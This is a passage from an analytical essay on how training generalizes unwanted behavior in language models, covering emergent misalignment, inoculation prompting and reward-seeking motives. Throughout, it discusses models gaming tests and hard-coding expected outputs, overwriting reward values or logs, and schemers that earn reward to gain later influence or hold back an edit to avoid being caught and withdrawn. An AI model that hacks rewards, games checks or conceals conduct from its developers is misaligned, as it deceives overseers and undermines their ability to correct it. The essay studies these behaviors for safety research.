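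*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises the strongest doubts about robustness. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick reversal largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. Answer length, which nobody was trying to teach, had strongly affected what the model appeared to learn. This weakens claims about how easily models lose a wide class. It doesn't contradict the comparison of narrow and general solutions, because Rao and colleagues did not repeat that comparison. They also studied mainly one dataset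 and a single model.

A result from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly supports Soligo and colleagues. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under 29 schedules for the size of the training steps. They looked for a run that fit the advice at least as well as another while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no meaningful example. We would expect this if the narrow solution is hard to reach. But unlike the KL penalty, a new schedule doesn't push a model toward the narrow solution, so the runs may all have reached similar solutions.

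How broad an effect looks depends partly on how the subjects are divided. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo replied to a reader who doubted that emergent misalignment exists, saying that the issue seems to be one of definitions. The team counts medicine and finance as different domains because they differ in meaning. If the model instead groups questions by whether someone is asking for advice, going from one to the other takes little generalization.

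### Examples and rewards

In all of this work on emergent misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned models on example answers and used no reward. Training made the models more likely to produce those answers, but Catania's definition of a functional class requires responses to become more common because of their consequences, and an example answer has none. Fine-tuning is still related to training with reward. For an example answer a to prompt x, fine-tuning changes the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a | x). The policy gradient multiplies the same expression by r − b, the reward minus the baseline, and applies it to answers that the model produced itself.

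A network structure that makes a wide class easier to learn from examples may also make it easier to learn from reward, but this is uncertain because the two kinds of training differ. Reward can make answers less likely as well as more likely, and it works only on what the model already tends to do. If a model rarely gives bad medical advice, reward would have little to strengthen, whereas 6,000 examples supply the advice directly. Li and colleagues used only fine-tuning on examples and leave open whether their account extends to reinforcement learning.

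### Why similar hacks are not "any available means"

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, favors the wide reading of transfer between hacks. It describes the trained model as "increasingly guided by whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to optimize". The experiments support a more modest claim. For each one, the table gives a fairly narrow class that covers both the behavior that training taught and the behavior that became more common alongside it.

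| Experiment | Taught in training | Also became more common | A class that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Giving in to users | Gaming code tests | Submitting poor answers that score well |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Rewriting the checker | Writing in expected outputs | Passing visible tests without solving the problem |
| Marks and colleagues | Exploiting 47 errors | Exploiting other errors | Writing what reward models score too highly |
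| Soligo and colleagues | Bad medical advice | Harmful answers elsewhere | Giving harmful answers |

All four results count against the narrowest descriptions. If a model learned only to give in to users, it would not start cheating on coding tasks. But the first three classes are much narrower than "satisfying the evaluator by any available means", and the fourth has nothing to do with satisfying an evaluator. In the experiment on the 47 errors, for example, a model that would never edit its scoring code could have produced the same results as one that would edit it at the first chance.

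We can't assume that the class extends beyond the hacks in the test. On any account of learning, we would expect a model to generalize from one hack to similar hacks, even if generalization fades with distance. Editing scoring code is very different from flattery. It takes a different skill, involves a file instead of a person, and works even if the answer to the user is bad. These differences don't show how far apart the two are for the model, but that distance could be measured the way Li and colleagues measured distance between prompts.

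The rates are also lower than the wide description predicts. Llama-2-7B solved fewer than a third of the coding problems before any reinforcement learning, so a model that used any available means would have had reason to game most of them. The Hacker with sycophancy training gamed 28.3%. Perhaps it missed the other opportunities or had only a moderate tendency to cheat. To test the wide description, researchers would have to make sure the model knows about each means, then check whether it switches to whichever scores best. The test with the news articles comes closest, since the model took up a new trick after reading that the trick would score well, but it could change only its own answer.

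## Whether the same rewarded outputs can teach different classes

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case trains a second copy of the model. This copy gives the same 800 answers and gets the same scores, but each training prompt has an extra line asking it to praise the user. If the two copies behave differently on prompts without that line, we can't tell from a list of rewarded answers alone how broadly to describe what a model learned from them.

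Researchers have run experiments much like this one, mostly with example answers instead of rewards, and call the method inoculation prompting. A theoretical argument, the behavioral selection model, implies that two models could learn different things even if their prompts, answers and scores were all the same.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In inoculation prompting, a developer takes training examples of some unwanted behavior, adds to each prompt an instruction to behave that way, and fine-tunes a model on them. The developer then uses the model without the instruction. Two teams described the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

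Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short math questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to use both Spanish and capitals, even on unrelated questions. In other runs, they used the same answers but added an instruction to every training prompt. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals produced a model that answered in Spanish without them.

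In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. On new questions, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the team added the instruction about Spanish to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, studied behavior closer to reward hacking. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on programming problems in which every example solution just returned the output that the visible test expected. They then used two hidden tests to check whether the model's own solutions worked. If the training prompts had asked for code that passed only the visible test, the model cheated less and solved more problems than if they had not. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training,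 even though all its training examples were cheats. They think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples.

Their experiment on sycophancy is closest to the hypothetical case. A user proposes a solution to a math problem, and the example answer praises the user, confirms the solution and then works through the problem. The user is right in every example, so "agreeing with the user" and "agreeing with correct solutions" both fit the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model tended to agree with wrong solutions too. Most instructions that told it the user was correct reduced this tendency, even on other kinds of math problem.

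Instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but mostly failed to reduce its agreement with wrong solutions, and some increased that agreement. Every example contained both praise and agreement, and the instruction affected which of them the model carried over. For this model, praise and agreement were therefore at least partly separate classes, though a reader could have put both under "flattering the user".

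Small changes in wording can matter a lot. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but it was much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond".

### Whether any instruction would do

A model might show less of a habit simply because the test prompts look different from the training prompts. Tan and colleagues checked this by training on insecure code, which normally produces emergent misalignment. They compared two instructions with nearly the same wording. One told the model that its code often contained a subtle error, and the placebo told it that users often asked for code. Only the instruction that mentioned errors prevented the wider misalignment.

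A much shorter instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, yet the models still learned the narrow behavior each dataset taught. Soligo and colleagues had needed a penalty on changes outside medicine to get a similar result, but one sentence in the prompt was enough to make a model learn a narrower class from the same answers.

Wichers and colleagues also tried four instructions unrelated to cheating, which worked much less well than the relevant ones. In general, an instruction worked better if it made the model show more of the unwanted behavior before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating by the model Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Qwen-2-7B was an exception. None of the instructions made it cheat before fine-tuning, perhaps because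 it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but they worked anyway.

The instruction doesn't have to mention the behavior. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompts was about as effective against Spanish as an explicit instruction, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The effect seems to depend on what the model expects after reading the instruction, although the result for Alice shows that a learned association isn't always enough.

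### Why a request changes what the model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. Fine-tuning changes a model most when it finds an example unlikely. If z is the raw score that the network gives to answer a before converting its scores into probabilities, then

∂ log π(a | x) / ∂z = 1 − π(a | x).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.01 to an answer in Spanish. Fine-tuning then pushes that answer's score up with a strength of 0.99. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The example then changes the model less, so the model is less likely to start answering in Spanish everywhere.

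Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shifting the Gradient* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on answers with an "evil" persona, which raised its score for evil answers to about 92 out of 100. When the training prompts asked for evil answers, the score reached only about 32. Random sentences in the prompts left 97% of the effect, and neutral instructions left 95%. Instructions to be sycophantic left 66% on average, but final scores for individual instructions ranged from 12 to 84, so an instruction sometimes reduces how much the model learns a trait that the instruction doesn't mention.

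The relevant instructions made the evil answers easier to predict, as Tan and colleagues would expect. The average loss per token (a word or part of a word) fell from 3.703 to 3.358, so the model gave each token about 41% more probability on average. Neutral instructions raised the loss to 3.831.

Grant and colleagues also looked at the gradient, which determines how fine-tuning changes the model. They found a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes evil answers from others, and measured how closely the gradient aligned with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. Adding the instructions reduced the alignment from 0.0122 to 0.0023, so the examples almost stopped pushing the model in the evil direction.

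But this shift does not explain the protection. When the team removed the part of the gradient along that direction, training without an instruction still made the model evil, with a score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the removal. Training with the instructions still protected it, with a score of 1.1, compared with 1.2. (These runs were shorter than the others, so the scores are not comparable with those above.) The instructions must therefore also change something else about what the model learns.

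### One history or two

If a model's training history is just a list of answers and scores, the two copies of the flatterer have the same history. The extra line would then only lead us to describe that history differently, for example as "doing as asked" instead of "flattering the user".

But fine-tuning and the policy gradient both rely on ∇ log π(a | x), where a is the answer and x is the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the update even if the answer and its score stay the same. The two copies therefore have different training histories. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes inoculation as putting training data in a new context so that the model learns a different association between prompts and behavior.

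Inoculation therefore proves that answers and scores are not the complete training history, but it doesn't prove that one complete history can teach two classes. Adding the prompts to the record wouldn't settle how finely to distinguish training histories either, because the placebo instruction also changed the prompts and made little difference to what the model learned. We can only find out which differences between two records matter by experimenting on the model.

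The full record also doesn't show that the second copy learned to praise only on request. Every prompt contained the request, so a policy of always praising would have scored just as well, and counting only the differences among competing variants would not favor either policy. If the copy stops praising when the request is removed, that is because of how the model understood the request before training began.

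Both October papers used example answers, so the comparison doesn't cover training with reward. With reward, a request for praise would make the model praise more, so the answers would no longer be the same. To avoid this, Wichers and colleagues propose having the model answer the original prompt and then updating it as though the prompt had included the request.

There is some evidence that the method works in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarizes experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to hack rewards during training and became misaligned in other ways. When an instruction presented the hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment disappeared.

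Giving the model the same message as background knowledge does not seem to be enough. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then rewarded it for cheating on 103 programming problems. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment.

### A habit that depends on the prompt

An inoculated model may have learned the unwanted habit only for prompts that contain the instruction. In one test from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning led a model to identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time. A model trained with an inoculation instruction did so almost 100% of the time when the instruction was in the prompt. When a model was trained with a different instruction, the behavior returned only for prompts very close to the one used in training.

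A prompt can bring a habit back without asking for it. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could still produce misaligned answers from models they had inoculated while training them on insecure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used instructions that contained an invented word. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still led to misaligned answers, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

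An instruction must therefore have a suitable meaning to work during training, but afterward a prompt that merely resembles it can trigger the habit. Grant and colleagues also found that behavior depended on context. Most of their inoculated models' remaining evil answers disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed from the one used in training.

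A description of the learned behavior also has to say when it occurs. A class could include many ways of pleasing an evaluator but apply only to prompts that ask for them. A developer who tested such a model only on ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned any of them.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, consider how models could differ even without any change to the prompts. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), they define cognitive patterns as computations in a model that influence what it does. Training selects a pattern when the behavior it causes gives the pattern more influence over later behavior. A pattern counts as a motive if it favors whatever actions the model expects to bring about a particular result. They use the term only to predict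 behavior, so a motive need not be a separate part of the network.

Their main example is a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw the process as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

- The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives.
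- The tests and the score together determine the reward.
- The reward determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have once the developer puts the model to use.
- That influence has further effects, such as how much power the model gains in the long run.

One can judge how strongly training favors a motive by finding the motive's intended result on the graph and checking whether pursuing that result also increases the motive's influence.

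A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as one for passing tests and one for pleasing the reward model. If these motives are balanced in the right way, the kludge earns as much reward as the reward-seeker. Suppose both can choose from the first two actions in the table during training, and the third becomes available only afterward.

| Action | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
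|---|---|---|---|
| Write a correct program | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Write in the expected outputs | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Overwrite the reward | 0 | 0 | 100 |

During training, the reward-seeker and the kludge both hard-code the expected outputs. The reward-seeker does so because it earns a reward of 12 instead of 11, and the kludge because it values passed tests and reward-model points, which also add up to 12. Training therefore can't favor either one. Once they can overwrite the reward, the reward-seeker does, but the kludge keeps hard-coding outputs because overwriting the reward adds neither passed tests nor reward-model points.

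A third possibility is a schemer, which earns reward only to gain influence later for some other purpose. It would also behave the same way during training.

The motives in a kludge may apply only in certain situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model at Anthropic that tried to hack its reward when coding but behaved well in conversation. Saying only that this model is or isn't a reward-seeker would leave out when it tries to hack its reward and when it behaves well.

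### The number in the log file

Training can also strengthen a motive whose goal has no effect on training. Suppose the reward used in training also appears in a log file, and a model has a motive to raise the logged number. Editing the log would raise that number but would not change the reward used in training, so it would not strengthen the motive. If the model can't edit the log, or if passing more tests is easier, it will raise the logged number by passing tests. This also raises the reward used in training, so training strengthens the motive.

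The model had no access to files during training, so a motive to get a high score in the log would have led it to praise users, just as a motive to please them would. If it had instead been able to leave out the praise and write a 10 in the log, training would still have used the score of 5. The average score across the 800 answers was 6.5, so the answer's weight would have been −1.5, making such answers less probable. The log motive would have lost influence because the model had acted on it successfully.

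If this model later gets access to the log and edits it, it acts on a motive that training strengthened. Training would have weakened that motive if the model had been able to edit the log during training, but the opportunity never came up.

"Raising the stored score" is also ambiguous in this example, because the stored number could be one that training uses or one that only the developer reads. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a model that wants a high value for the reward used in updates. It would overwrite that value if it found a way to, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low reward. A model that cares about the log would instead raise the logged reward, even if the reward used in updates stayed low. As long as the two rewards always agree, we cannot tell these models apart from a record of training.

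### Reasons to expect wide motives

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that varied training favors wide motives. A kludge of narrow motives has none that suits a new kind of task. If the model knows what would score well, a motive to get reward can lead it to the right action, and training will then strengthen that motive. They compare this to the way language models learn general patterns that help predict many texts, rather than just memorizing each one. A reader replied that larger models also memorize more of their training text, which looks more like a kludge.

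*Physics of RL* (2026) makes the argument from variety more precise with a mathematical model similar to the replicator equation. In this setup, the trained model can do each task with or without reasoning about reward, and what it learns on one task partly carries over to others.

A simplified model shows why training on a variety of tasks could matter. In the replicator equation, the logarithm of a pattern's odds grows at a rate equal to its advantage. Suppose that on each task, reasoning about reward has an advantage until narrower habits catch up, which adds 1 to its log-odds on that task. Suppose also that a tenth of this effect carries over to every other task. Training on n tasks then adds 1 + 0.1(n − 1) to the log-odds on each. If the pattern starts with a probability of 1%, its log-odds must rise by about 4.6 to reach even odds, which takes about 37 tasks. If it starts at 0.01%,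 they must rise by about 9.2, which takes about 83 tasks.

*Physics of RL* bases this conclusion on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives better results on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do. If the narrower skills carry over better, they catch up sooner, and variety may not help reward-seeking. The post also leaves out any effect that learning a narrow skill has on reasoning about reward, and treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. It presents the result as a hypothesis to test. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking, so a skill's generality is not enough to make it reward-seeking.

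The other main argument for wide motives is simplicity. A network might need fewer parameters to represent one motive that works everywhere than many motives for different situations. Redwood Research replies that this doesn't favor reward-seeking in particular. A model could instead seek high reward for each action, or seek to have influence after training whether or not it gets reward. These motives are about as simple and general as reward-seeking, and would often lead to the same behavior in training.

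Motives that produce the same rewarded outputs could still lead to different choices about a reward edit. A reward-seeker would probably make the edit if it believed it could get away with it for the current task. A model that wants influence after training might leave the code alone, because the developer could discover the edit and withdraw the model. So knowing that a model learned some broad motive is not enough to predict whether it would make the edit.

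### Reasons to expect narrow motives

As with relational functions in Millikan's theory, the variety that matters is in how training scores answers, and much of training may lack it. A developer might use thousands of different tasks but only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and one reward model. A kludge with one motive for each kind of reward could then score as well as a reward-seeker.

Speed may also favor kludges. A model that has learned to praise opinions can do so immediately, while a reward-seeker may first have to work out who is judging it and what they want. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a reward-seeker could also rely on quick habits for familiar tasks, which weakens this argument.

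Habits from before reinforcement learning matter too. Many models probably finish training without having tried hacks that would have earned more reward, so their behavior stays closer to what they learned from text. A model that gets caught using a hack a few times early in training and receives low scores may also never try a subtler version that would have worked. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which the strategies tried at the start can determine the final solution.

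These are reasons to think one motive more likely than another, but Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim to know which one training will produce. They also warn that their approach won't be very useful if each step of training depends heavily on the steps before it, because no single causal graph would then describe the whole process.

### What researchers have tested

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, or the people they work for. In training, the grader usually rewards what those people want, so the team fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents in which the two differed. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these were reversed. The difference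 in behavior between the copies shows which of the two the model follows.

The test used versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different points in one training run, all without safety training. It put the model in a situation where it could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
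|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A different test on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, used choices of coding style. Training that model to hack its reward increased the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more of a reward-seeker, at least on coding tasks. It does not test the argument from variety, because the later version of o3 had also had more training. Højmark and colleagues give a related reason to doubt that adding more varied tasks would remove reward-seeking. A low score on a new task can expose a narrow motive, but a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly will score well on every task. Their test also concerns whose preferences the model follows,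 not how far it would go to satisfy them, and a model could break a promise to satisfy the grader without ever editing the scoring code.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the effect of earlier habits by training versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for hacking coding tasks. The original model's rate of hacking on one set of new coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The versions with rules also learned to hack such problems, but they hacked less than the original model on tasks unlike the training, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts certain words.

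Similar rewards thus led to different behavior on unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect if earlier habits limit the class. But the versions with rules already hacked less on those tasks before hacking was rewarded, so they may have kept that difference without learning a narrower class from the new rewards. Each model also wrote its own answers, so the rewarded outputs were not identical.

The arguments from simplicity and speed rest on reasoning about networks, not on experiments like these. A direct test of the argument from variety would be to train copies of one model on the same number of tasks but with different numbers of scoring methods, and compare how the copies respond to a new method. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments, starting with models that already reason about reward often enough for training to act on that reasoning.

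### What each account of grain can use

Looking for the cause of high scores doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a kludge that gave the same answers. More varied scoring would help only if the kludge sometimes scored lower than the reward-seeker.

Neander's account can distinguish them, and also praise on request from praise in general, by what each responds to. But if a mechanism responds to any prompt that looks like the training instruction, even one that means the opposite, its response function may be to react to a wording pattern that the developer never thought of as a category.

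On Millikan's and Papineau's approach, the function of the log motive is to produce approval or reward, depending on where along the causal chain the description ends. The number in the log never helped the motive survive, because training did not use it. Praise helped it survive by raising the reward along with the number. Editing the log produces neither approval nor reward, even though it satisfies the motive.

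Anyone who bases the description on how the behavior generalizes can accept all these results, because under Catania's distinction one descriptive class can produce different functional classes. But a developer then cannot apply a finding about one model to another just because both earned reward for the same answers. The developer has to probe each model separately, and the probes should include the training instruction, paraphrases of it and its negation.

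Pluralists can say that "flattering the user" describes both copies in the example at the start. But a report that used only this description would omit the difference that best predicts what the copies will do. The copy that learned to praise on request might also fall under "doing what the prompt asks", which covers a huge range of actions but not an edit that nobody requested.
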